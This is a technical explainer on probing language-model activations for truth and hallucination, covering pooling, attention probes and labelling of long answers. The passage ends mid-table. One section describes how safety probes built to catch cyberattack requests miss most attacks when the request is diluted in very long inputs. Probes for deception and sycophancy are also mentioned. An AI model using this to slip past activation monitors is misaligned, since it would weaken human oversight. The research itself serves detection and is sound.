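# Why probes built for fixed-answer tasks struggle with free-form text, and what the alternatives are

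## What a linear probe is and what a closed-ended task gives it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a neural network's internal numbers to find out what information those numbers carry. With language models, the systems behind chatbots, the information might be whether a sentence is true, whether an answer is correct, or whether a word is a noun or a verb. Probing takes little compute, since the language model isn't changed and a simple probe has only a few thousand parameters. It is also common. *Holmes*, by Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues, reviewed 274 studies of what language models represent about language and found that 74% used such classifiers.

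Researchers developed linear probes on closed-ended tasks, where the answer comes from a short fixed list such as yes/no or A to D. Language models are now used mostly for open-ended generation, which produces free text of any length and wording. Probes work less well on this kind of text.

### Activations and the probe

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a vector of numbers for that token, called an activation or hidden state. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. If each word is one token and the full stop is another, "The city of Paris is in France." has eight tokens, and the model computes 256 activations for it, or about a million numbers.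 An activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the full stop's activations can reflect the whole sentence.

A linear probe takes one of these vectors, h, and returns a number between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The product w·h multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers by its weight and adds the results, b shifts the total, and the sigmoid function σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and p depends only on how far along that direction h lies. This is why the phrase "truth direction" appears in work on true and false statements.

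To train the probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the target model (the language model under study), stores the activations, and writes y = 1 for a true statement and y = 0 for a false one. The target model stays frozen throughout. Training then looks for the w and b that make the logistic loss, averaged over the examples, as small as possible:

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A true statement with p = 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11, and one with p = 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3, so confident mistakes increase the loss most. For each example, gradient descent changes w in proportion to (y − p)h. This moves w towards the activations of true statements that scored too low and away from those of false statements that scored too high. The problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

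The name "probe" comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which studied image classifiers and compared its probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. In ResNet-50, the probes' error in naming the object in a picture fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last block of layers. Since no layer can hold more information about the picture than the picture itself, the error fell because that information became easier for a linear classifier to use.

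This is the usual argument for keeping probes linear, and *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), which looks for signs of reasoning errors in activations, uses a linear probe for this reason. But a linear probe's failure doesn't show that the information is absent, because the information may be present in a non-linear form, as *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell used the method to classify sentences as true or false. They collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, trained on five topics and tested on the sixth. Their classifier was not a linear probe but a small neural network with three hidden layers. Using the best layer of each language model, it averaged 71% accuracy on one model and 83% on another.

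### AUROC and calibration

Accuracy depends on where one sets the cutoff between "true" and "false". Many studies therefore report AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives two true statements scores of 0.95 and 0.80, and two false ones 0.85 and 0.70. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving all four scores would leave it at 0.75, because only their order matters.

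A probe is calibrated if its scores match how often the statements are true, so that about 80% of the statements it scores at 0.8 are true. The probe in the example is badly calibrated because its scores average 0.825 but only half the statements are true. With the usual cut-off of 0.5, it labels all four statements as true and gets two right. With a cut-off of 0.75, it gets three right.

Azaria and Mitchell had this problem with 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b, one of their two language models. At the 28th of the model's 32 layers, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of just 64%. Raising the cut-off to about 0.88, a value they chose on 30% of the sentences, brought accuracy on the rest to 71%. Flagging single answers requires a good cut-off, which AUROC doesn't measure, and choosing one takes labelled examples of the kind of text in question.

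### One true/false probe from dataset to score

The standard example comes from Marks and Tegmark's *The Geometry of Truth* (2023). They filled the template "The city of [city] is in [country]" with cities of more than 500,000 people, leaving out ambiguous names and city-states, and wrote one true and one false statement per city. Each country appeared about as often in the false statements as in the true ones. Otherwise, statements ending in "China" might have been mostly true, and a probe could have scored well by detecting that word.

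To find the right token, Marks and Tegmark used patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. One prompt ended with the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, and a second replaced Chicago with Toronto, making the claim true. They copied activations one at a time from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far LLaMA-2-13B's output shifted from FALSE towards TRUE. Three places mattered: the city name, the end of the statement (its last word and full stop), and the end of the prompt. They chose the full stop, at layer 15. They trained on a random 80% of the statements and tested on the rest.

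Poulis and colleagues later trained a probe on the same kind of city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onwards, the AUROC on held-out statements was close to 1. They then applied the probes to negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Between layers 4 and 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning that nearly every false statement scored above nearly every true one. The early probes had apparently learned something like "this city and this country go together", which coincides with truth only when the statement isn't negated. Probes trained on the same data in the middle layers handled both forms. So a near-perfect score on held-out data did not show that a probe had learned truth, and the problem appeared only on a test set built differently.

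### What free text takes away

A closed-ended task gives a linear probe four things that the probe does not provide itself: one exact label per example, one obvious token to read, test data in the same form as the training data, and an output too short for its wording to reveal the answer. For example, "Is it true that Lima is the capital of Peru?" is a closed-ended prompt, while "Tell me about Lima." is open-ended.

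The first prompt has a correct answer, and the model's reply either matches it or doesn't. The second might produce four paragraphs on history, climate and food, with most claims right, one wrong and a few debatable, so no single 0 or 1 fits. Even a single sentence can be hard to label when a model words it freely. Azaria and Mitchell had three people check the 245 model-written sentences, and all three marked as false the claim that Lima gets an average of one hour of sunshine a day, although it is true in winter. Azaria and Mitchell describe such sentences as more open than their templates. It is also unclear what the label should measure. Belinkov, in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), observes that a probing study must fix its property in advance, and for an essay on Lima that property could be accuracy, completeness, candour or several other things.

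In a yes/no task, it is also usually clear which activation to read, either the one at the word "yes" or "no" or the one at the full stop of the statement being tested. For multiple choice, the probe in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) that tests whether an option is correct reads the activation at a known position for each option. A short free-form answer still contains exact answer tokens, the few that state the name or number in question. Four paragraphs on Lima contain dozens of positions a probe could read. By the end of them, Azaria and Mitchell warn, the activations may carry traces of both correct and incorrect claims. They suggest subtracting the activation after the previous statement from the activation after the current one, but they did not test this.

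Questions about capitals are worded alike, so a probe trained on Lima and Quito gets similar inputs when tested on Bogotá, whereas essays vary in length, tone and subject. A comparison in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) gives an idea of how much the templates help. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's result on templated sentences, with 83% average accuracy for Llama 2-7b at its best layer. They then trained and tested the same kind of classifier on answers the model had written to trivia questions, and the average fell to 59%.

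The comparison is imperfect because Servedio and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in about half of ten attempts, which are hard cases by design, and because another language model supplied the labels. But the answers were still short and factual, very different from essays, and training the probe on the same kind of text did not fix its poor performance. Moving a probe from short benchmarks to long responses is a larger change than the one in this study.

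The reply "yes" looks the same whether it is right or wrong, but a person or another language model can often grade an essay from its hedges, vague passages, contradictions and length. GPT-4 saw only the text of the 245 model-written sentences and labelled 84.4% correctly, compared with 71% for Azaria and Mitchell's classifier with its better cut-off. When the text is this informative, a good probe score may reflect only what any reader could see. Azaria and Mitchell checked for this on their templated sentences by training the same classifier on the output of BERT, an older and much smaller language model, and accuracy was 54%. That result rules out crude cues in the wording, but not the possibility that a better-informed reader could judge the sentences from the text alone.

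### A decodable property need not be used

Even on city sentences, probe results need to be interpreted with caution. The probe is trained separately from the target model, so its score reflects what is in the activations and doesn't establish whether the target model uses the property to produce its output. Belinkov counts this gap among the main limits of the method.

Experiments that intervene on activations have given mixed evidence about whether models use the information that probes find. Elazar and colleagues, whose work Belinkov describes, removed properties such as part of speech from a model's activations. They found that removing a property with a high probe score did not necessarily make the model much worse at predicting words. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust activations, and the model did better on sentences designed to test agreement.

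Marks and Tegmark compared two ways of finding a truth direction: logistic regression, as above, and subtracting the average activation of false statements from that of true ones. Both gave similar accuracy on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. They also added each direction to the activations of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's TRUE/FALSE judgement moved, on a scale where 0 is no effect and 1 is a complete switch. With directions learned from city statements, logistic regression scored 0.13 and 0.19 in LLaMA-2-13B, while the difference of averages scored 0.77 and 0.90. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, most of the gap disappeared. The difference in effect, which accuracy did not reveal, may not matter much for a plain detector, but it matters a great deal for the claim that a probe has found what a model "believes".

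### A strong probe can learn the task itself

The other caution is about the classifier. With enough capacity and data, a probe can learn almost any task from activations that preserve the input, whether or not the model represents the property in any organised way. Hewitt and Liang, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), proposed a test. Their real task was to label words with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it wherever the word appeared, so that a probe could succeed only by memorising the list. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On activations from ELMo, an early language model, they obtained:

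| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The accuracies on the real task are nearly the same, but the large non-linear probe could learn random tags almost as well as real ones. Azaria and Mitchell ran a similar check by shuffling their true/false labels. Accuracy on the training sentences dropped from 86.4% to 62.5%, so their classifier could memorise some of the data but not most of it.

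According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, high selectivity indicates that the activations encode the property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74% on random tags even though other tests suggested it learned little by itself, and attributes the problem to assuming that random labels cannot be in the activations. But when a tag depends only on the word, a probe can easily recover it from any activation that identifies the word.

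The same doubt applies to a result in *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025). Across a range of models, selectivity was 0.4 to 0.6 for grammatical form, such as tense, and near zero for a word's dictionary form. Li and Subramani attribute the near-zero selectivity to memorisation. But a word almost determines its dictionary form, so the real task and the control task are both look-ups, and a large gap between them was unlikely.

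Longer text needs a different control because truth is a property of whole statements, and Belinkov notes that it is unclear how to extend word-by-word random labels to properties of sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) offers one adaptation. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success is more common early in the reasoning than late, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC margin of about 0.28 on a Llama model and 0.26 on a Qwen model.

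## Which tokens a probe should read in a long response

A 300-token response produces 300 activation vectors at each layer, but a linear probe takes one vector and returns one score. To score the whole response, a researcher has to decide which activations to use and how to combine them, a step called pooling. Using the activation at the full stop was enough for the city statements, but in longer text, whether the probe works can depend on this choice.

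### Four pooling rules

Let s_i = w·h_i + b be the probe's raw score for token i, before the sigmoid turns it into a probability. For a response of N tokens, the usual rules are:

| Rule | Score for the response |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_N |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_N) / N |
| Maximum | the largest of s_1, …, s_N |
| Learned weighting | a_1 s_1 + … + a_N s_N, where the weights a_i add up to 1 |

A probe can read only the last token, whose activation is the only one that can draw on the entire response, or it can pool activations from many tokens. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) argues for pooling because each activation holds earlier context only in compressed and filtered form, so many positions together contain more information than any one of them.

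The last token may also come well after the model has given its answer. In *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) let models write up to 30 tokens in answer to factual questions. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct often kept going until it hit the limit. Asked whether two film directors had the same nationality, it answered no, then contradicted itself and finished with yes. Reading the activation at the end of the first sentence instead raised the average AUROC of every detection method they tried. The gain was smaller for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which usually stopped after one sentence. This fix relies on the answer coming early, as it does in short factual responses but not necessarily in essays.

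Before applying any rule, researchers must also decide which tokens to include. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Bajwa and Poesio found that formatting markers made up 53% of the tokens in a training example for one of their probes. They excluded these markers, which were identical in both classes and diluted the pooled signal. For their deception probe, they used only tokens from the response, because the instructions before it told the model to be honest or deceptive and so revealed the label.

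### Exact answer tokens

The best-known evidence that token position matters comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024). They had four open models answer questions from ten datasets, with no restrictions on the length or wording of the answers. They labelled each answer right or wrong and trained linear probes to predict the label from the activation of a single token. They focused especially on exact answer tokens, which they define as the tokens that would change whether the answer is correct if they were modified.

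For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probes had these AUROCs on trivia questions, on sentences where the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to, and on arithmetic word problems:

| Token read | Trivia | Pronouns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Last exact answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The signal was already fairly strong before the response began. It weakened as the model wrote, peaked at the exact answer tokens, then fell and partly recovered near the end. The advantage of reading the exact answer tokens was sometimes small or absent. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, moving from the last token to the exact answer raised the AUROC on trivia only from 0.81 to 0.83. With the base version of Mistral-7B, the last token was slightly better on questions about film roles.

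*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) reports consistent trends whether its probes read the final token, the token before the exact answer or the last token of the exact answer. This suggests that the paper's conclusions don't depend on which of these positions is used, but the probes' accuracy may still differ between them.

Finding the exact answer in a response takes a separate step. For open factual questions, Orgad and colleagues searched the response for the known correct answer and, if it wasn't there, asked a language model to copy out the relevant words. Wang and colleagues object that a detector in real use would not have the correct answer, and that a helper model adds overhead. But extraction can work without the correct answer. When Orgad and colleagues had each model extract the short answers from its own responses to 1,000 trivia questions, the extraction succeeded 95% to 99%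 of the time.

A probe could also pick up on differences in how the answers were located. Text search mostly finds the right answers and the helper model finds the wrong ones, and the two may draw an answer's boundaries differently.

Orgad and colleagues also trained probes on one dataset and tested them on the others. They reported the larger of the AUROC and 1 minus the AUROC, which counts a reversed signal as a success and means no result can fall below 0.5. Most results were above 0.5, but this is therefore weak evidence for a general truth signal. A more informative test is their comparison with a simple baseline, the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token it wrote) among the exact answer tokens. On new datasets, the probes rarely beat this baseline, and the exceptions were mostly pairs of tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues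 conclude that models encode several notions of truth, each tied to a skill. On this evidence, even a probe that reads the right token needs training data similar to the data it will be used on.

### When no token states the answer

Every question in those ten datasets has a known correct answer, and Orgad and colleagues leave open-ended tasks to future research. Their definition of an exact answer token requires a single answer, so it does not apply to a four-paragraph response about Lima.

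One suggestion for summaries is to probe the most meaningful entities, such as names. This would give many readings per response, most of them from tokens with nothing wrong. According to *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025), invented entities make up a very small share of long texts and are mixed in with genuine content.

Some faults cannot be traced to a particular token. An answer about a medicine may leave out a dangerous interaction, two paragraphs may contradict each other although each would be fine alone, and flattery or evasiveness may build up over a whole page.

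### How a small error disappears, and what it costs to catch it

Suppose a response has 300 tokens, of which three give a wrong date. A probe that works well on single tokens assigns 0.9 to each of these three and 0.1 to the other 297. The mean is

(3 × 0.9 + 297 × 0.1) / 300 = 0.108

If a probe scores correct tokens at 0.1 and wrong tokens at 0.9, a 300-token response with three wrong tokens has a mean score of 0.108, compared with 0.100 for a response with no errors. The difference of 0.008 is the 0.8 gap between the two scores multiplied by the 1% of tokens that are wrong. In a 3,000-token response with the same error, the difference would be 0.0008.

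A difference of 0.008 is harder to detect the more the means vary for other reasons. Suppose subject and style add normally distributed variation across responses, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The AUROC for classifying responses is then about 0.61, not much better than guessing, even though the probe identifies every wrong token.

The maximum solves this problem, since it is 0.9 for the response with the error and 0.1 for the clean one. But real probes make mistakes, and the maximum needs only one. Suppose that each correct token has a 0.1% chance of a high score, independently of the others. The chance that a clean response of 300 tokens contains at least one false alarm is

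1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 0.26

The detector flags about 26% of clean 300-token responses and 95% of clean 3,000-token responses. To flag only 1% of clean 300-token responses, the probe could raise a false alarm on no more than about one token in 30,000.

Assuming that tokens are independent usually overstates the problem, because neighbouring tokens have similar activations and false alarms tend to cluster. If false alarms always came in blocks of ten, the detector would flag about 3% of clean 300-token responses instead of 26%. Taking the maximum over only a few tokens also limits false alarms, as *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) does within each named entity.

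The example is also biased against the mean, because it puts the whole problem into three tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for conversations in which a model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. High stakes are usually a property of the whole conversation. They compared six pooling rules on Llama-3.3-70B, training on synthetic examples and testing on six other datasets.

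Attention pooling (a learned weighting), an average weighted by the probe's own scores, and the plain mean did best, with small differences between them. Of these, the mean did best when training data were scarce, which makes sense because it has no weights to learn. Using only the last token consistently worked poorly. Taking the maximum came close to the best rules on one medical dataset, possibly because specific words determine the label there.

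Bajwa and Poesio compared last-token, mean and attention pooling on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, high stakes and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim). They too found that the best method depends on the behaviour and the data.

### Attention probes

An attention probe learns the weights from labelled examples. It has a query vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets, and a value vector v, which scores the token's content as w does in an ordinary probe:

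a_i = exp(q·h_i) / (exp(q·h_1) + … + exp(q·h_N))

p = σ(a_1 (v·h_1) + … + a_N (v·h_N) + b)

The exponential function makes every weight positive, and the division makes the weights add up to 1. Training adjusts q, v and b together and needs only one label per response, so nobody has to mark where the error is. If q is zero, every token has weight 1/N and the probe is a mean probe. If q·h_i is far larger for one token than for the rest, that token gets nearly all the weight.

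In the example above, suppose q·h_i is 5 higher for the three wrong tokens than for the others. Each wrong token then gets e^5, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary token, and the three together get 60% of the total weight. With the same token scores, the weighted average is 0.58, compared with 0.108 for the plain mean.

EleutherAI tested attention probes on two small Gemma models. Its version can have several heads, each with its own query and value, and the probe adds up their outputs. Each head also has a learned bias towards earlier or later tokens. On 11 text-classification datasets from the MOSAIC collection, which includes news topics, product reviews and banking queries, probes with eight heads mostly beat mean probes, while probes with one head had mixed results.

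On a second collection, Neurons-In-A-Haystack, last-token probes generally beat mean probes, and eight-head attention probes were not clearly better than last-token probes. The second result is a little surprising, because an attention probe with an extreme position bias is a last-token probe, so it can represent a rule at least as good. Training did not reliably find a better one.

EleutherAI concludes that attention probes mostly perform about as well as probes that use either the mean or the last token, whichever is better on a given dataset. This is a modest gain, useful to someone who doesn't know in advance which to choose. The datasets also consist of existing labeled texts that the models read, so the results are weak evidence about responses that the models write themselves.

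### What happens when inputs grow long

Learned weights can fail when the text is much longer than the training examples. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks among the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. The requests in the training data were under 10,000 tokens long. For the long test inputs, they placed a harmful request before, after or in between whole code repositories. Harmless inputs built in a similar way averaged more than 900,000 tokens. They set each probe's cut-off on short inputs. The figures below are percentages:

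| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 13.69 | 99.13 | 0.5 |
| Attention | 9.98 | 87.88 | 0.0 |
| Maximum, after attention training | 8.35 | 0.0 | 43.97 |
| Maximum in training and use, 20 heads | 9.51 | 0.0 | 82.14 |
| Maximum, after rolling-window training | 8.12 | 1.73 | 1.85 |
| Rolling window | 8.58 | 3.03 | 1.23 |
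| Attention, trained on long inputs | 9.40 | 1.34 | 1.17 |

All of these except the linear probe first pass each activation through a small neural network. The mean and attention probes did reasonably well on short attacks but missed most of the long ones, as one would expect from dilution. In a long attack, the mean probe divides by a far larger N, and the attention probe's denominator grows with every added token, even if each gets very little weight. If the invented response had 30,000 tokens instead of 300, its three wrong tokens would have 1.5% of the weight instead of 60%, and the score would drop from 0.58 to 0.11.

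On long inputs, Kramár and colleagues' attention probe raised no false alarms and missed seven in eight attacks, which is the opposite of the "overtriggering" they describe. Some of the missed attacks may still have scored above most harmless inputs. With a cut-off chosen on short inputs, an attack with a diluted score counts as a miss even if it scores above the harmless inputs.

Taking the maximum for each head removed almost all the misses, but the false-alarm rate ranged from 1.85% to 82.14%, depending on the number of heads and how the probe was trained. Even if each token independently had only a one-in-a-million chance of causing a false alarm, the probe would flag about 59% of harmless inputs that were 900,000 tokens long.

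The rolling-window probe, which Kramár and colleagues chose for further experiments, is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest. If the averages were unweighted, a window containing the three wrong tokens of the invented response would score 0.34, while a window with one isolated false alarm of 0.9 would score 0.18. A cut-off of 0.3 would catch the error and ignore the false alarm, and adding text elsewhere would not change either score.

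An attention probe trained on long inputs worked about as well, so the architecture can handle them, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. There was little reason to avoid ordinary attention when the training and test data had the same form. On a set of public classification tasks, it had a slightly higher median AUROC than the versions that take a maximum.

Kramár and colleagues tested probes only on inputs and describe probes on model outputs as an important direction for future work. Few responses are near 900,000 tokens long, so dilution would usually be milder. But a wrong date takes up only a few tokens, probably fewer than most requests for help with a cyberattack.

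## Labelling the parts of a long answer that are right and wrong

A probe's training examples need labels, and a long factual response rarely fits a single label. In *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025) had Mistral-7B-Instruct write biographies of 100 famous people. The biographies were split into 2,234 claims, of which 72.9% were correct, so the average biography contained about 22 claims, about six of them wrong.

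A biography with twenty true statements and three false ones could be graded 87% correct, but that grade wouldn't show which statements are false. Labelling each statement would show this, but the 3,300 biographies that Shelmanov and colleagues used for training and validation contain more than 57,000 claims, far too many to check by hand. Researchers therefore automate the labelling, and automatic labels can be wrong in ways that change the results.

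### Word overlap and response length

The trouble starts with short answers, because there are many ways to word a correct one. A common automatic method compares the answer with a reference answer word by word. ROUGE-L, a score designed for summaries, finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts. Dividing the length of this sequence by the length of the answer gives the precision P, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives the recall R. The score is

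F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Studies of hallucination (plausible text that is false or invented) often count an answer as correct if it scores at least 0.3 or 0.5.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this fails with a cut-off of 0.3. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model answered "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the answer's twelve words matches the reference, "1813", so P is 1/12, R is 1 and the score is 0.15. The correct answer therefore counts as wrong. Asked for the number of episodes in a television season, a model answered "23 episodes". This scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so the wrong answer counts as correct.

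If the reference is one word, a correct answer of n words gets a ROUGE-L score of 2/(n + 1). This drops below 0.3 once n reaches six, and the label then mostly measures length. On a set of Google search questions, 7.8% of Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers were correct according to ROUGE-L labels, compared with 39.0% when another language model graded the same answers.

Bad labels also distort detectors' scores. On these questions, flagging longer answers gave an AUROC of 0.93 with ROUGE-L labels and 0.63 with the language model's labels. The same change of labels lowered the AUROC of perplexity, which is higher when the model assigned less probability to its own words, from 0.85 to 0.58. This is a drop of 31%, which the paper reports as 45.9% because it divides by the lower score. With ROUGE-L labels, repeating sentences in the answers raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.96 after four repetitions,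 even though it added no information.

Only some labelling errors do this kind of damage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes errors that are unrelated to a detector's scores from errors that are correlated with them. If a grader flips 10% of the labels at random, and the two classes are the same size, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.90 appears to have 0.82, and one with 0.70 appears to have 0.66. These random errors lower both measured AUROCs but don't change which detector ranks higher.

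When the labels and the detector share a bias, the ranking of detectors can change. Many detectors use the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of five tokens has a probability of 0.59 and one of 50 tokens has 0.005, whether or not the answers are true. Such a detector scores long answers as doubtful and ROUGE-L marks them as wrong, so the detector seems to find errors when it is partly measuring length.

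Santilli and colleagues tested eight detectors with seven ways of labelling answers, on four datasets and four models. The ranking of the detectors changed with the labelling method. Detectors that used only length did well with labels based on word overlap or on similarity between text embeddings, but came last when language models supplied the labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* found that wrong answers tended to be longer, even when a language model did the labelling. For Mistral, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.71, close to the best detector's 0.73. Length can therefore be a real clue as well as an artefact, so a study of probes needs to report how well length alone identifies wrong answers.

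### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a language model that labels or grades text in place of a person. For short answers, its prompt usually contains the question, a reference answer and the answer to be graded, and it returns a label such as "correct", "incorrect" or "refuse". Its labels depend less on length because it can recognise the date in a twelve-word sentence.

Santilli and colleagues compared several labelling methods with human judgements of 450 answers, each labelled by four people. LLM judges agreed with the human labels most closely. *The Illusion of Progress* reports agreement with people of 0.72 for its LLM judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L, but its 200 answers were chosen to feature disagreements between the two methods. The figures therefore show which method to prefer, but they are weak evidence of how accurate either is on ordinary answers.

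Santilli and colleagues recommend checking a judge against human judgments on each new task. They also warn against using the same language model both as the judge and as part of the detector, since the two could make the same mistakes.

These studies used questions with known answers. A biography has no reference text, so a judge must decide what to check and then find evidence for it.

### Entities checked by web search

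*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, by Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, is the most detailed attempt to label the right and wrong parts of long answers for probes. Earlier systems checked long texts by rewriting them as lists of short claims and looking up each one. This is slow, because one sentence can yield tens of claims that each need several searches, and the rewritten claims no longer line up with the tokens of the response. Obeso and colleagues instead labelled entities, such as names, dates, places and citations. An entity occupies a definite span of consecutive tokens, and a monitor can check it as soon as the model has written it.

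The prompts came from LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for facts, and from about ten times as many new ones. The new prompts included 20 questions on each of 1,000 narrow topics, 500 requests for biographies, about 1,000 requests for text with citations and 500 questions about well-known US court cases. The models were also asked to give as many specific details as possible. This creates many opportunities for error, so the responses probably contain more invented details than everyday ones do.

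Claude 4 Sonnet, a language model with web search, then acted as the judge. Obeso and colleagues instructed it to copy out the shortest span containing each entity, look for evidence, and label the entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. An entity had to be correct in its context, so a real person in the wrong role would count as an error. They treated the last two labels as "hallucinated", so a true but obscure detail could be classed with an invented one. The judge occasionally labelled text that wasn't in the response, so they discarded every span without an exact match.

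They checked the labels in several ways. A person who searched the web independently agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 spans. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. In a second test, they had a language model rephrase Wikipedia passages and plant 904 factual errors in 100 samples. The pipeline found 729 of them (80.6%), but also flagged 15.8% of the entities that were still correct. Claude correctly labelled every span it picked out that contained a planted error, so the misses were all errors it had never selected for checking.

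False positives matter most when few entities are wrong. If 100 of 1,000 entities are wrong and the pipeline performs as it did on Wikipedia, it will correctly flag about 81 and wrongly flag about 142, so only 36% of its "hallucinated" labels will mark real errors. If 300 of the 1,000 are wrong, the share rises to 69%. Obeso and colleagues also acknowledge that Wikipedia facts are easier to verify than most.

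A third check replaced Claude 4 Sonnet with the stronger Claude 4 Opus on 224 responses, which changed the probes' AUROC by only about 0.01. But the two judges come from the same developer and may make the same mistakes. The same pipeline also labelled the training and test data. If it tends to flag obscure details, a probe that learns to do the same will score well, which is the kind of shared bias Santilli and colleagues describe.

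The spans are short, with a median of five tokens, and 90% have at most 13. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) also finds a median of five tokens, with a mean of 9.4, in RAGTruth, whose responses are based on supplied source texts. Errors there come in runs, since a token is hallucinated 90% of the time after a hallucinated token and 0.6% of the time after a correct one. In one of the test sets in *External Observers May See More Clearly* (2026), built from the responses of a small model, TinyLlama, the average span is about 27 tokens long and spans cover 59% of all tokens. Scores are hard to compare across datasets that differ this much in where they draw span boundaries and how much text the spans cover.

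### A loss function for spans

Each token inside a span takes the span's label, and every other token gets the label 0. This creates a new problem, because a span can be longer than the error in it. If the year in "born in 2002" is wrong, perhaps only the final "02" deserves the label 1, but "born" and "in" get it too. Obeso and colleagues therefore combine two terms:

L = (1 − ω) Σ_i w_i BCE(y_i, p_i) + ω Σ_s BCE(y_s, max p_i within s)

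BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the logistic loss from the city example. The first sum runs over all tokens i and the second over all labelled spans s. The weight w_i is 10 inside a span and 1 elsewhere, so the many ordinary tokens don't dominate the loss.

Suppose the year is wrong and the probe gives "born", "in", "20" and "02" scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, the four token losses are 2.30, 2.30, 1.61 and 0.11, so training would mostly raise the scores of "born" and "in", which are just as common before correct dates. The second term, the span-max loss, uses only the highest score, so one high-scoring token is enough to keep it at 0.11. If the year were right, the span-max loss would be 2.30, and training could reduce it only by lowering the highest score until every token in the span scored low.

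On its own, the span-max loss would work poorly early in training because it uses only the highest-scoring token in each span, and in an untrained probe that token is more or less arbitrary. Obeso and colleagues therefore increase ω from 0 to 1 during training, which shifts the probe from the token-wise loss to the span-max loss.

The same rule applies in testing, where an entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. For long responses, the AUROC is computed only over labelled entities, so false alarms on other words don't count against the probe. A live monitor would have no labelled spans. *Features as Rewards* (2026) handles this with two probes, one that predicts whether a token belongs to the same entity as the token before it and another that classifies the entity as hallucinated or not.

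*Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) counts tokens instead of entities. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe in the example would find one of the four wrong tokens, a recall of 25%, whereas the span-max rule would give it full credit for finding the entity. Counting tokens is a stricter test of whether the probe marks where an error starts and ends, but that may not matter to a reader who only needs to know that a date is doubtful.

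### Results on long answers

Obeso and colleagues trained probes on about 25,000 labelled responses from five models. These are the AUROCs for responses by Llama-3.3-70B:

| Method | Long factual answers | Long medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
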